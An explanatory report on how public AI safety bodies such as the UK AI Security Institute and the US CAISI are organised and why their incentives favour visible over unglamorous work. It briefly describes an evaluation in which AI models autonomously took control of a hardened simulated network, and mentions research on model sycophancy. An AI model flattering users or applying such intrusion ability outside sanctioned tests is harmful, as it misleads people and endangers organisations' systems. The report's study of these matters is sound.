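# How publicly funded AI safety research bodies are designed, and how their incentives divide effort between visible and unglamorous work

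## What are public AI safety bodies, and which of their work is visible or unglamorous?

A public AI safety body is a government-funded or government-steered organisation that tests AI systems, or conducts or funds research on their safety. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Other governments followed, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten more countries, including France and Japan. The British and American bodies concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

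Governments set up these bodies because they knew too little about the AI systems that companies were releasing. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for what is now AISI, made this case. Most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, with no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests, such as those related to national security, also required secret knowledge that only a state holds. A government that might one day regulate AI also had to understand it first. The paper gave the institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It also said the institute would not be a regulator, declare any system safe, or be responsible for a company's decision to release one.

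### How the British and American bodies began

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November, the month of the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). The taskforce's researchers became the core of the institute, which is a directorate of the science department. The taskforce's other duties, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed with civil servants in the department. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

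The American AI Safety Institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 the department renamed it CAISI and adjusted its priorities. The name changed again in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* describes. The body's NIST page is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The first two tasks listed there match, almost word for word, those in the Commerce Department's 2025 renaming announcement, as reproduced by SSTI, with "SI" in place of "AI". This report uses CAISI for both periods.

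Araujo and colleagues group these two with Japan's institute, founded in February 2024, as a "first wave". All three are technical government bodies that work only on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office, which dates from the same period, also tests models, but it enforces the EU AI Act as well.

### Five kinds of work

Araujo and colleagues sort the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation, with model testing a part of all three. Sorting the work by what it produces is more useful for asking where effort goes, and gives five kinds.

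The best-known work of these bodies is evaluating models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold, and a pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the developer releases the model. AISI published an example on 1 December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with serious defences and no deliberately planted way in. Each model started on a machine connected to that network, without login details for the company's systems, and had to take administrative control of the research division's computers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for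 GPT-6 Astra.

A second kind of work is building and maintaining the tools these tests need. One is Zero Energy, and another is Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for writing and running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. Someone has to fix its bugs and keep it working with each new model.

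Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as intended. In April 2026 AISI announced a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they would like to hear. *Ask Don't Tell* found that the way a user phrases an input changes how sycophantic the model is, and its title suggests that asking rather than telling reduces it. Work like this doesn't require a new model or secret information, and universities and companies do it too. Under the British founding paper, the institute was therefore to take up research that others were neglecting.

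Standards and guidance are documents on how developers and users can test or secure a system. CAISI writes them with other parts of NIST, and following them is voluntary. The process is slow. Under its original name, CAISI published one set of guidelines for developers as a NIST public draft, and then had to publish a second public draft. More recent topics, listed in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, include the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) and ways to make evaluations reproducible.

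The last kind is grant-making, in which the body pays outside researchers. The Alignment Project, a fund AISI launched in July 2025, does this for alignment research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should avoid overstretch because its technical staff are its scarcest asset, and they give "becoming a research funder" as an example.

### Two tests of visibility

The same body may spend a month on a report that makes the evening news or on repairs to software that ministers don't know about. Visible work produces output that people outside the body can see and soon give credit for. Unglamorous work is work that others rely on but that earns little outside credit, or earns it only after years.

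Several of the tasks below come from CAISI's December 2025 list of projects. The list includes testing how well models can hack, "vetting" benchmarks (fixed sets of problems researchers use to compare models) for statistical validity, and checking automated scoring, in which one AI model marks another's answers. The timings are rough estimates.

| Task | Who outside can observe the output | When credit comes | Result |
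|---|---|---|---|
| Public report on a newly released model | Anyone | Within days | Visible |
| Public comparison of American and foreign models | Anyone | Within days or weeks | Visible |
| Confidential briefing for ministers | Ministers and officials | Within days, from a few people | Visible inside government only |
| Award of research grants | Anyone, for the award; specialists, for the findings | At once for the award, after years for the findings | Visible at first |
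| Unpublished pre-deployment evaluation | The developer and some officials | Within weeks, from a few people | In between |
| Paper on alignment | Mostly other researchers | After months or years | In between |
| Voluntary guidelines | Companies and specialists | After months or years | In between |
| Maintenance of shared test software | Its users, mostly when it breaks | Seldom | Unglamorous |
| Check on a benchmark or an automated scorer | A few specialists | Late, if ever | Unglamorous |
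| Replication of an earlier result | A few specialists | Late, if ever | Unglamorous |

The middle rows matter because "outside" can mean the newspapers or a single minister. A briefing that no journalist reads may still impress the person who decides the budget. It can also suddenly become public. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AISI believes, without being certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported the remark in the United States.

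A task can also move between rows. Nobody sees the upkeep of Inspect, but the launch of a new version is publicly announced. Replications go unnoticed until one overturns a famous result. The labels therefore apply to a particular output at a particular time, and readers cannot tell from a body's published list of projects alone how much of its effort is visible.

Whether work is visible or unglamorous does not determine its value. The Zero Energy report was about as visible as a public laboratory's work gets, and it was useful. AISI gave the findings to the prime minister before publication, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber (*OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments and warned that those from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. Its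 deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, added that none of the advice was new. But following it had become more urgent, and a public test was a good way to convey that.

Understanding the report's visible result also depends on the unglamorous work of checking the test and documenting its faults. AISI disclosed that a misconfigured router had let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than the designers intended. The models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and one Windows protection was disabled because it worked badly in the simulation. Without these details, readers will overestimate the result. Haigh cautioned that it does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

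Press coverage tends to focus on a different part of AISI's report. TRT Haber reported in its headline that the model beat the test in five hours, and gave 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 in the text. Both are about a third of the medians in AISI's report, so they presumably describe one fast run.

Unglamorous work is also not always useful, since a body can maintain a tool for years after it has stopped measuring anything. Zero Energy came close to this the first time it was used. TRT Haber reports that AISI had planned to use it for several months, but its director, Henry de Zoete, said the models got past the defences the first time his staff tested them. AISI can no longer use a test that every strong model passes to rank those models by success or failure, and maintaining the range would not change that. It may still be able to rank them by time and cost, where GPT-6.2 Astra did much better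 than GPT-6 Astra, but the designers had hoped to learn more than that.

### Access by permission

Much of the visible work depends on developers giving the bodies models to test before release. Most do so under voluntary access, which the company grants by agreement and may withdraw. AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, and giving it one would take legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. According to its founding paper, the institute's research and evaluations would depend on access, for which it relied on companies' pledges. In the United States, companies work with CAISI "on a voluntary basis", in NIST's words. Members of Congress have proposed compulsory pre-deployment evaluations, but in *United States*, a lawyer's survey from November 2026, Tam found that none of these bills had become law.

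This arrangement proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. AISI did not get Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. It had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to a letter from de Zoete to a parliamentary committee, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic's compliance with the request is less certain than the headlines suggest, because the company said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. By December AISI had tested a pre-release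 version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Because access is voluntary, a company can decide which version of its product a public body sees and for how long, which limits what the body can find. The body also has a reason to stay on good terms with the firms whose products it tests. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reports the fear that this closeness could undermine the institutes' impartiality. Some evidence is more reassuring. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* reports that some AI companies told the think tank they had chosen to work with AISI because it did the best work. If that is typical, careful measurement helps to win access. But CFG calls the evidence anecdotal, and saying they chose the best examiner also makes the companies look good.

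Some of the five kinds of work depend on companies' cooperation more than others. In April 2026, NIST described CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. CAISI needed nobody's permission because the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Repairing Inspect or checking a benchmark requires no privileged access either. If a company withdraws its cooperation, it therefore disrupts pre-deployment evaluation first and doesn't affect most of the unglamorous work. Because of this difference, Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to develop Inspect into the standard tool of the whole industry, so that the institute could help shape the field even if the companies or the White House kept the newest models from it.

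## Why might a public body favour work that can be seen?

Several theories from economics and political science suggest that a public AI safety body will do too little work such as repairing its software or checking a benchmark, even though nobody outside can stop it from doing as much as its budget allows. The theories originally concerned hospitals, schools and famines, and the oldest dates from 1976. The common idea is that funders can reward only what they can see, and the people they fund adjust to this.

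### What the funder can count

*A theory of government enterprise* (Lindsay, 1976) compares government enterprises with private ones. A patient who pays for a hospital bed notices whether the nurses are kind and the doctor explains the treatment, and may go elsewhere next time. Congress pays for veterans' hospitals but isn't the patient, so it sees mostly budgets and counts of output. A manager whose budget depends on those counts has a reason to move money away from whatever Congress can't observe. Lindsay predicted that a government hospital would look cheaper than a private one, because it would leave out things that cost money but aren't counted.

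His evidence came from the hospitals of the Veterans Administration (VA), the US agency that cared for former soldiers. The Mackinac Center's *Forestry*, which includes a think tank's table of studies on public and private costs, summarises his finding that a patient-day cost less in VA hospitals than in private ones. VA patients also stayed longer and had less serious cases. The theory would predict long stays if the funder counts days. GAO, the audit office of Congress, listed the number of acute inpatients and the days patients spent in extended hospital care among typical measures of VA output.

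This evidence is weaker than the theory. The last days of a long stay usually cost little, and so does treating patients who aren't very ill. Either would lower a hospital's average daily cost even if the hospital neglected nothing. The comparison also did not adjust for the type or quality of care.

The VA also changed. In 1994 it began trying to cut unnecessary hospital stays. A trade article, *Study* (2004), reports research finding that the VA halved the time veterans spent in hospital without lowering the quality of care. NBER's *VA Hospital Care Improves Health and Lowers Cost* describes other research in which the VA did better on both health and cost. The researchers couldn't settle why, but one possibility they raise is that VA hospitals are funded according to the needs of enrolled veterans, whatever treatments they provide. If that is part of the explanation, Lindsay was right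 that how the funder pays matters, but the neglect he described isn't a permanent feature of public hospitals.

Lindsay later blamed the failings of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) on public provision itself. Spicer (1982), in *The Economics of Bureaucracy and the British National Health Service*, disagreed, and assumed that NHS officials were as honest and hard-working as anyone else. He attributed the failings to three conditions: someone other than the user paid for the service, staff couldn't keep what they saved, and the service had little competition. He noted that American health care, with its private insurers, shared much of this. AISI also meets the first condition, since taxpayers fund Inspect and its users pay nothing. The government therefore has no price it can use to judge what another month of repairs is worth.

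Spicer's argument also gives funders a good reason to ask for visible output. Parliament could not press the NHS for efficiency because it did not know what a given level of care ought to cost and had to rely on the NHS for most of its information. A science minister is in a similar position when a team reports six months of "infrastructure work", which may have repaired something important or achieved very little. If the minister stops asking for evidence, the team can more easily do unglamorous work, but it can also more easily do nothing.

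### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned this reasoning into a general model of the multitask problem, in which people rewarded for one measurable task tend to neglect others that are harder to measure. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get more drilling in basic skills and less curiosity and creative thinking. If a factory pays workers for each item they make, they may take poor care of the machines. The factory is the closer parallel to a body that publishes many test results and lets its test software decay.

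In the model, an employee divides effort between a measured task (1) and an unmeasured one (2). The employer chooses α₁, the pay for each unit of measured performance. When the employee does some of both, the best rate is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more of each task is worth to the employer. The C terms describe how the burden of doing slightly more rises with the work already done. Since nobody pays for task 2, the employee does it only until a little more would become a burden. An extra unit of task 1 raises the burden of doing more of task 2 by C₁₂, so the employee cuts task 2 by C₁₂/C₂₂ to offset the increase. The numerator is therefore the value of one more unit of measured work, minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator lowers the rate further if the measure is noisy (σ₁²) or the employee dislikes risk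 (r).

The numerator can be zero or negative, in which case a bonus for the measured task does harm even if the measure is perfect. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for work that is worthless without its unmeasured part. Their example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure attention to detail. If the builder can shift effort freely between the two, any bonus for finishing on time leads the builder to put no effort into the details, so the owner does best to pay a fixed fee.

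This only works if people do something useful without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume they do, because work is pleasant up to a point, and that up to this point employees will divide their time as the employer prefers. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, explain why public bodies might employ many such people. People who care about an organisation's mission will work hard for it with weaker financial incentives, so an organisation that recruits them needs bonuses less.

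A serious reply to pessimists about these incentives is that staff who care about the mission may do unglamorous work anyway. A researcher who joins AISI because they worry about dangerous models may check a benchmark simply because a wrong one would mislead people. But the same worry could make them want to write the report that warns the public, so caring about the mission protects unglamorous work only if staff believe the mission needs it.

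### Careers, votes and complaints

Career concerns are a more likely source of bias in a public AI safety body than bonuses, because civil servants mostly earn fixed salaries. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) models officials who work hard because good results persuade others of their ability. It finds that these incentives weaken when an agency has several missions, and weaken further when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning outsiders are unsure which ones the agency is pursuing.

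CAISI may be such an agency, since its projects include hacking tests, voluntary guidelines and vetting benchmarks. An outsider who sees that it has published no replications can't tell whether the staff did them badly, did them quietly or had orders to do something else. The staff therefore lose little by skipping replication. A report on a newly released model is much easier to interpret. Dewatripont and colleagues' result is about how hard officials work. The bias towards visible tasks is a further inference, but a natural one if some tasks are easier to judge than others.

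The same paper suggests a reply, because it finds that professionalisation gives an agency a sense of mission. Professionals also care what their peers think, and peers can see the value of a careful replication that would mean nothing to a minister. A researcher who hopes to move to a good university or company has a reason to impress their peers.

Spicer's account of the NHS shows the risk of relying too much on professional norms. Without good measures of performance, the service left many decisions to its doctors. The length of hospital stays varied widely for the same condition, and nobody had rigorously tested most of the procedures in use. Doctors were reluctant to evaluate their own treatments, even though few occupations have stronger professional norms than medicine. Professional reputation will also protect alignment research better than replication if researchers admire new findings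 more than repeated ones.

Elected politicians also have a reason to favour visible work. Mani and Mukand (2007), in *Democracy, Visibility and Public Good Provision*, ask why some democracies prevent famines but tolerate widespread malnutrition. In their model, voters judge a government's competence by the results they can observe. Whether a famine occurs tells them a lot, but a modest improvement in malnutrition tells them little, even if they care about it, because malnutrition has many causes besides government policy. A government that wants to look competent therefore moves money to the problem with the clearer result. More democracy can widen this gap in spending, because voters' judgement then matters more to the government.

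A minister can point to a test of a famous new model, and journalists will understand it. A flawed benchmark does its harm slowly, as malnutrition does, and few voters would connect that harm with the minister. If Mani and Mukand are right, closer supervision by politicians could worsen the bias toward visible work, unless those politicians have advisers who can judge the technical work.

Oversight also depends on who complains. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003) observes that governments seldom pay officials by results and mainly control them through costly investigations of individual cases. According to Chicago Booth's *From 2005* (2005), a summary of the same idea, overseers usually look for signs of error before they step in, and often learn of them from the people the agency serves. They will hear complaints from people wrongly refused a benefit, but probably not from people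 wrongly given one.

Complaints should protect some unglamorous work, such as software maintenance and the accuracy of critical reports, better than they protect replication. If an update breaks Inspect, its users will notice within days and say so. Companies have good reason to object to a public report that makes their model look worse than it is, though complaints will do less to correct a report that flatters them. When nobody replicates an evaluation, there is no user to complain, and a mistake may stand for years.

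### Which tasks are hardest to supervise?

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted agencies by whether managers can see what their staff do all day and whether they can see the results. The last column below, which applies his scheme to AI safety bodies, is not Wilson's.

| Wilson's type | Can managers see the work? | Can managers see the result? | Example | Similar task in an AI safety body |
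|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Tax collection | Paying out research grants |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime | Running an agreed set of tests on a new model |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war | Maintaining test software |
| Coping | No | No | Schools, police patrols | Long-term alignment research |

In a procedural agency, staff tend to concentrate on following the procedure because nobody can judge them by the result. An AI safety body can show that it ran every agreed test on a model, but it can rarely show that the tests prevented any harm. The number of tests it has run may then become its main evidence of success.

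Maintaining software looks easier to manage in this scheme than its low status suggests. A director who can't follow the code can still see whether the tests run, and can leave the details to people who take pride in them, as good craft agencies do. Coping agencies are harder to manage, and Wilson thought their managers would concentrate on whichever activities were easiest to measure. For example, a director of alignment research can easily count papers, and may have no better measure for ten years.

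### An invented example with 100 staff

An invented example shows how much harm the bias could do. A public body has 100 staff, with v of them on visible work and u on unglamorous work. The value to the public is 10√v + 10√u, so each extra person on either kind of work adds less than the one before.

One more person adds about 5/√v on visible work and about 5/√u on unglamorous work. If these amounts differ, the body can gain by moving someone to the task where they add more. The best split makes the amounts equal, which requires v = u = 50. The value is then 10√50 + 10√50, or 141.4.

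Suppose that the funder credits unglamorous work at a quarter of its worth, and the body maximises its credit, 10√v + 2.5√u. One more person now earns 5/√v in credit on visible work and 1.25/√u on unglamorous work. These are equal when √v = 4√u, so v = 16u. Since v and u add up to 100, u is 100/17, or about 6, and v is about 94. Public value falls to 97.0 + 24.3 = 121.3, a loss of 14%, but the body's credit rises from 88.4 to 103.1, so the funder believes the body has improved.

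In this version, the two kinds of work are separate, so neglecting a benchmark doesn't make the reports any worse. Suppose instead that they depend on each other and the public value is 2√(vu). An even split gives 2√(50 × 50) = 100. If the funder still credits the two kinds separately, the body still chooses about 94 and 6, which gives 2√(94.1 × 5.9), or about 47, so the public loses more than half the value.

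By the same calculation, if the funder credits unglamorous work at a fraction k of its worth, the body chooses u = k²v.

| Credit for unglamorous work | Visible staff | Unglamorous staff | Value if separate | Value if dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full worth | 50 | 50 | 141.4 | 100 |
| Three quarters | 64 | 36 | 140.0 | 96 |
| Half | 80 | 20 | 134.2 | 80 |
| A quarter | 94 | 6 | 121.3 | 47 |
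| None | 100 | 0 | 100.0 | 0 |

A funder who slightly undervalues unglamorous work does little damage in either version. If the funder values it at a quarter of its true worth, the damage depends mainly on whether the visible work needs the unglamorous work. The last row resembles the case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, whose punctuality is worth nothing without attention to detail. Evaluations of AI models are probably closer to the dependent version, because a report based on a faulty test can mislead everyone who reads it. Awarding research grants depends much less on whether someone maintains the body's test software.

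The heavy loss also requires a funder who can't tell a sound report from an unsound one. If the funder could judge the combined result and credited 2√(vu), the body would split its effort evenly. It would do the same if the funder credited only a quarter of that amount, because scaling the credit doesn't change which split maximises it. The funder therefore doesn't need to value maintenance for its own sake, as long as bad maintenance shows up in the reports soon enough to reduce the body's credit.

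Staff who care about the mission also change the result. If the body gives one third of its weight to true public value and two thirds to the funder's credit, it values unglamorous work at 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4), or half its worth, and assigns 20 people to it instead of 6. If two thirds of the weight goes to public value, it assigns 36 people, and almost all of the loss disappears. Even a moderate sense of mission would therefore help a great deal. A ring-fence, which reserves part of a budget for a stated purpose, would work without it, but someone has to choose the right size.

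The example assumes that the funder is wrong to credit only a quarter. If most of a real body's maintenance hours achieved nothing, a quarter could be a fair estimate and the 94 to 6 split could be right. Nobody can call the funder's scepticism a bias until the funder has some way to check unglamorous work.

### What this predicts for AI safety bodies

These theories predict that when a company releases an important model and staff are short, AISI, CAISI and similar bodies will take people off maintenance and replication before they take them off the report. They also predict that software with many users will do better than checks that nobody has asked for. The bias towards visible work should grow when the budget is in doubt or the mission is vague, and it should be weaker where the funder employs people who can judge a test. Researchers can examine the same mechanism in health care and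 science funding, where governments have attached rewards to targets.

Staff time records could count against the theory if they showed that a body kept up its replications through a busy month of model releases, or protected maintenance when its budget fell. It would also count against the theory if bodies with secure budgets divided their time in the same way as bodies with insecure ones. If a director delayed a report that ministers were waiting for because an internal check had failed, that would be weaker evidence against it.

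A large share of visible work would not by itself confirm the theory, because nobody knows the right split for a real body. An even split is best in the example only because the formula gives both kinds of work the same value. A lack of published replications is also weak evidence, since unglamorous work leaves few public traces. CAISI's list of projects includes vetting benchmarks, which is mild evidence against the most extreme version of the theory, in which nobody does unglamorous work. Inspect is harder to interpret, because a widely used new tool also brings credit. If the theory is right, neglect would come later, when the tool is old and needs repairs.

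A body may also publish many reports on new models simply because that is its job. The British government founded AISI to reduce surprise from advances in AI, and testing new models is a direct way to do that. We would expect a body that tests models because of its mission to be just as careful with tests that neither ministers nor the public will hear about, and a body that mainly wants credit to put its best people on the tests it can publish.

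## Where do these bodies sit in government, and what does that change?

Public AI safety bodies get credit for their work from different people. AISI's staff work for ministers, CAISI's staff work for a measurement agency, and researchers at Singapore's institute work for a university. Each host had its own standards for good work long before it was involved in AI safety. Those standards can affect which tests the staff run, how long they spend checking them and whether outsiders read the results.

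The table covers eleven bodies, including the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which pays for safety research but doesn't test companies' models. The entries for AISI and CAISI describe them as of late 2026. The others are based on laws and founding announcements, so some details may have changed. "Probably" marks an inference from how such hosts usually work.

| Body | Host | Legal basis | Who appoints the head | Powers over companies | Who decides what it publishes |
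|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Cabinet Office, after a move from the science department | Ministerial decision | Probably ministers | None | Probably its directors, though the prime minister can ask for publication |
| US: CAISI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Departmental decision | Probably the commerce secretary | None | NIST for guidance; unclear for reports on models |
| EU: AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision of 2024 and the EU AI Act | European Commission | Can demand documents, test models and seek fines | European Commission, within confidentiality rules |
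| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, with several ministries | Government decision | Probably the agency and the ministries | None | Probably the agency and the ministries |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Probably the research institute | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the Act | Probably the research institute |
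| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation of an existing centre | Probably the university | None | Probably its researchers |
| France: INESIA | Several public bodies under two coordinating offices | Government decision, with no new legal entity | Probably the coordinating offices | None | Probably each member for its own work |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Innovation ministry, with outside researchers | Government decision | Probably the ministry | None | Probably the researchers for their own papers |
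| India: AI Safety Institute | IT ministry, with partner institutions | Government decision | Probably the ministry | None | Probably the partners for papers and the ministry for guidance |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision | Probably the department | None | Probably the department |
| UK: ARIA | None; it is a separate public corporation | ARIA Act 2022 | A minister appoints the chair | None | Probably ARIA and the researchers it funds |

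Only the EU's office can force a company to cooperate. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised stronger protection against AI threats. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, found that his plans included no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

The last column contains a lot of guesswork. It is also the column most relevant to visible work, because whoever controls publication decides who can give the staff credit.

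### A unit inside a ministry

AISI began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On 22 July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and gave responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out the plan. Four months later AISI's website still described the institute as part of DSIT, but the page footer may have been out of date.

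Ministers have to answer questions, and they need something recent to point to. In September 2026 the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham in Parliament about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that a Cabinet Office spokesperson defended the government's record by saying that AISI had, just the week before, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release. A test of a famous model served this purpose far better than a week of repairs to Inspect would have.

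Credit can even come before there are any findings. In October, Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported this during the tests. The news was AISI's access, which had been in doubt for weeks.

The prime minister also sets deadlines for AISI. On 30 November Burnham asked it to publish, that same afternoon, a letter in which its directors had briefed him on the growing risks of AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The letter was already written, so publishing it took the staff little work. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also committed AISI to publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. That is more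 demanding, because the deadline is based on the diplomatic calendar rather than on how long the work takes.

These cases document what ministers ask for and how they use it. AISI staff may put off maintenance or replication to meet those requests, but this is an inference, and none of the cases shows it happening. It is plausible because a missed summit deadline would embarrass the prime minister, while few people would notice if a benchmark check slipped by a month.

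A host close to the prime minister can also help unglamorous work. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Someone who knows the tests well can explain to a prime minister why a benchmark needs checking, which should weaken the bias that Mani and Mukand describe. But this arrangement depended on one person, who gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and an adviser to a new AI taskforce, and the government had not yet named a new AI adviser to the prime minister.

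The Cabinet Office has another interest in AISI's results, because it also leads the adoption of AI across the civil service. A report that a model's safeguards are weak could embarrass the department if its own officials are buying that model. DSIT had the same two responsibilities, so the move didn't create this conflict, but it brought the conflict closer to the prime minister. There is no public evidence that either department has softened a finding. As part of the reorganisation, the government did create an agency to run operational services, including the government car service, at arm's length from ministers, but it left AISI out.

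AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* (July 2026). The article also cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that each new department costs at least £15 million upfront and far more in lost productivity. Staff departures would probably hurt software maintenance more than reports, because a new recruit can run an existing test within weeks but may need months to understand why old software behaves as it does.

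AISI's move also allows a before-and-after comparison, since the institute changed hosts but kept its mission and many of its staff. If briefings and announcements took a larger share of staff time after July 2026, that would suggest the host matters. However, AI incidents also became more common that summer and autumn, which would have raised demand for briefings under any host.

Australia chose the same form. In November 2025, its government announced an AI Safety Institute within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources to test systems and advise existing regulators. The institute's staff will probably get similar requests for announcements and briefings. Because the department's main purpose is to help industry grow, it may welcome a warning about a popular product less than a security ministry would.

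### A unit inside a standards agency

Most of NIST's guidance is voluntary, so the agency needs potential users to agree with it. Its staff bring together companies, researchers and other interested groups, publish a draft, collect objections and revise it. CAISI's first guidelines had to go through two public drafts. The stages before a draft can also take a long time, as they have in a newer project.

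The federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST and CAISI to work with outsiders on how organisations should respond to AI incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST then held a workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities, standards organisations and civil society, and published a report on the discussion. NIST now plans to set up a permanent "community of interest", convene a task group on AI agents and revise its main guide to incident response. In November 2026, about sixteen months after the plan, the agency was still working out what guidance to write.

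That record shows that the process is slow. How the process affects the content is harder to establish, but each round of comments gives someone a chance to object, and staff who want to finish have a reason to leave out claims that only a few experts accept. The guidance is therefore probably reliable on settled questions and thin on new ones. Thin coverage of new questions is a serious weakness in a field where a company may release several models between the first draft of the guidance and the final version.

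The same habits should be good for unglamorous work. NIST specializes in measurement, and its scientists can respect a colleague who finds a fault in a benchmark even if no politician hears about it. On 24 November 2026, NIST asked for public comments on a CAISI draft about evaluating "uplift", the extra ability that an AI system gives a person to carry out a task (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Such a document is unlikely to make headlines, but a standards agency is a natural place to write it.

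Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why the centre's reports on AI systems no longer appeared. The draft on uplift shows that CAISI hadn't stopped publishing everything. But its reports on models, which are its more visible work, seem to have stopped while its guidance on methods continued, which is the opposite of what a simple bias towards visible work would produce.

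One explanation is that a report on a named model can anger a company or contradict the White House, so a nervous host has more reason to withhold it than to withhold a technical draft. If so, whether the host wants publicity matters as much as whether the work can attract it. But nobody outside the government knows why the reports stopped, and CAISI's leadership troubles alone could explain the gap. In April 2026 a director was hired and dismissed within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

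CAISI's formal host may also have lost control of the centre's work. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report by the news site The Information that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited two White House officials to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier. The former officials who spoke to Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in which staff were asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, but both suggest that the White House has gained influence over CAISI. If they are right, CAISI's staff now have to satisfy both a standards agency that wants consensus and a more powerful White House that wants quick answers.

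### Part of a regulator

The European Commission set up the EU AI Office within its digital department in early 2024. The EU AI Act lets the Commission enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself and fining its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers began in August 2026.

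If the office tests a model and concludes that its developer has broken the law, the developer has a right to reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine. The office may then have to show which version of the model it tested, how often the test gives wrong answers and whether another team would get the same result. Staff who expect such a dispute have a strong reason to check the benchmark and repeat the experiment first, because the company's lawyers will search for errors that nobody looks for in an ordinary report.

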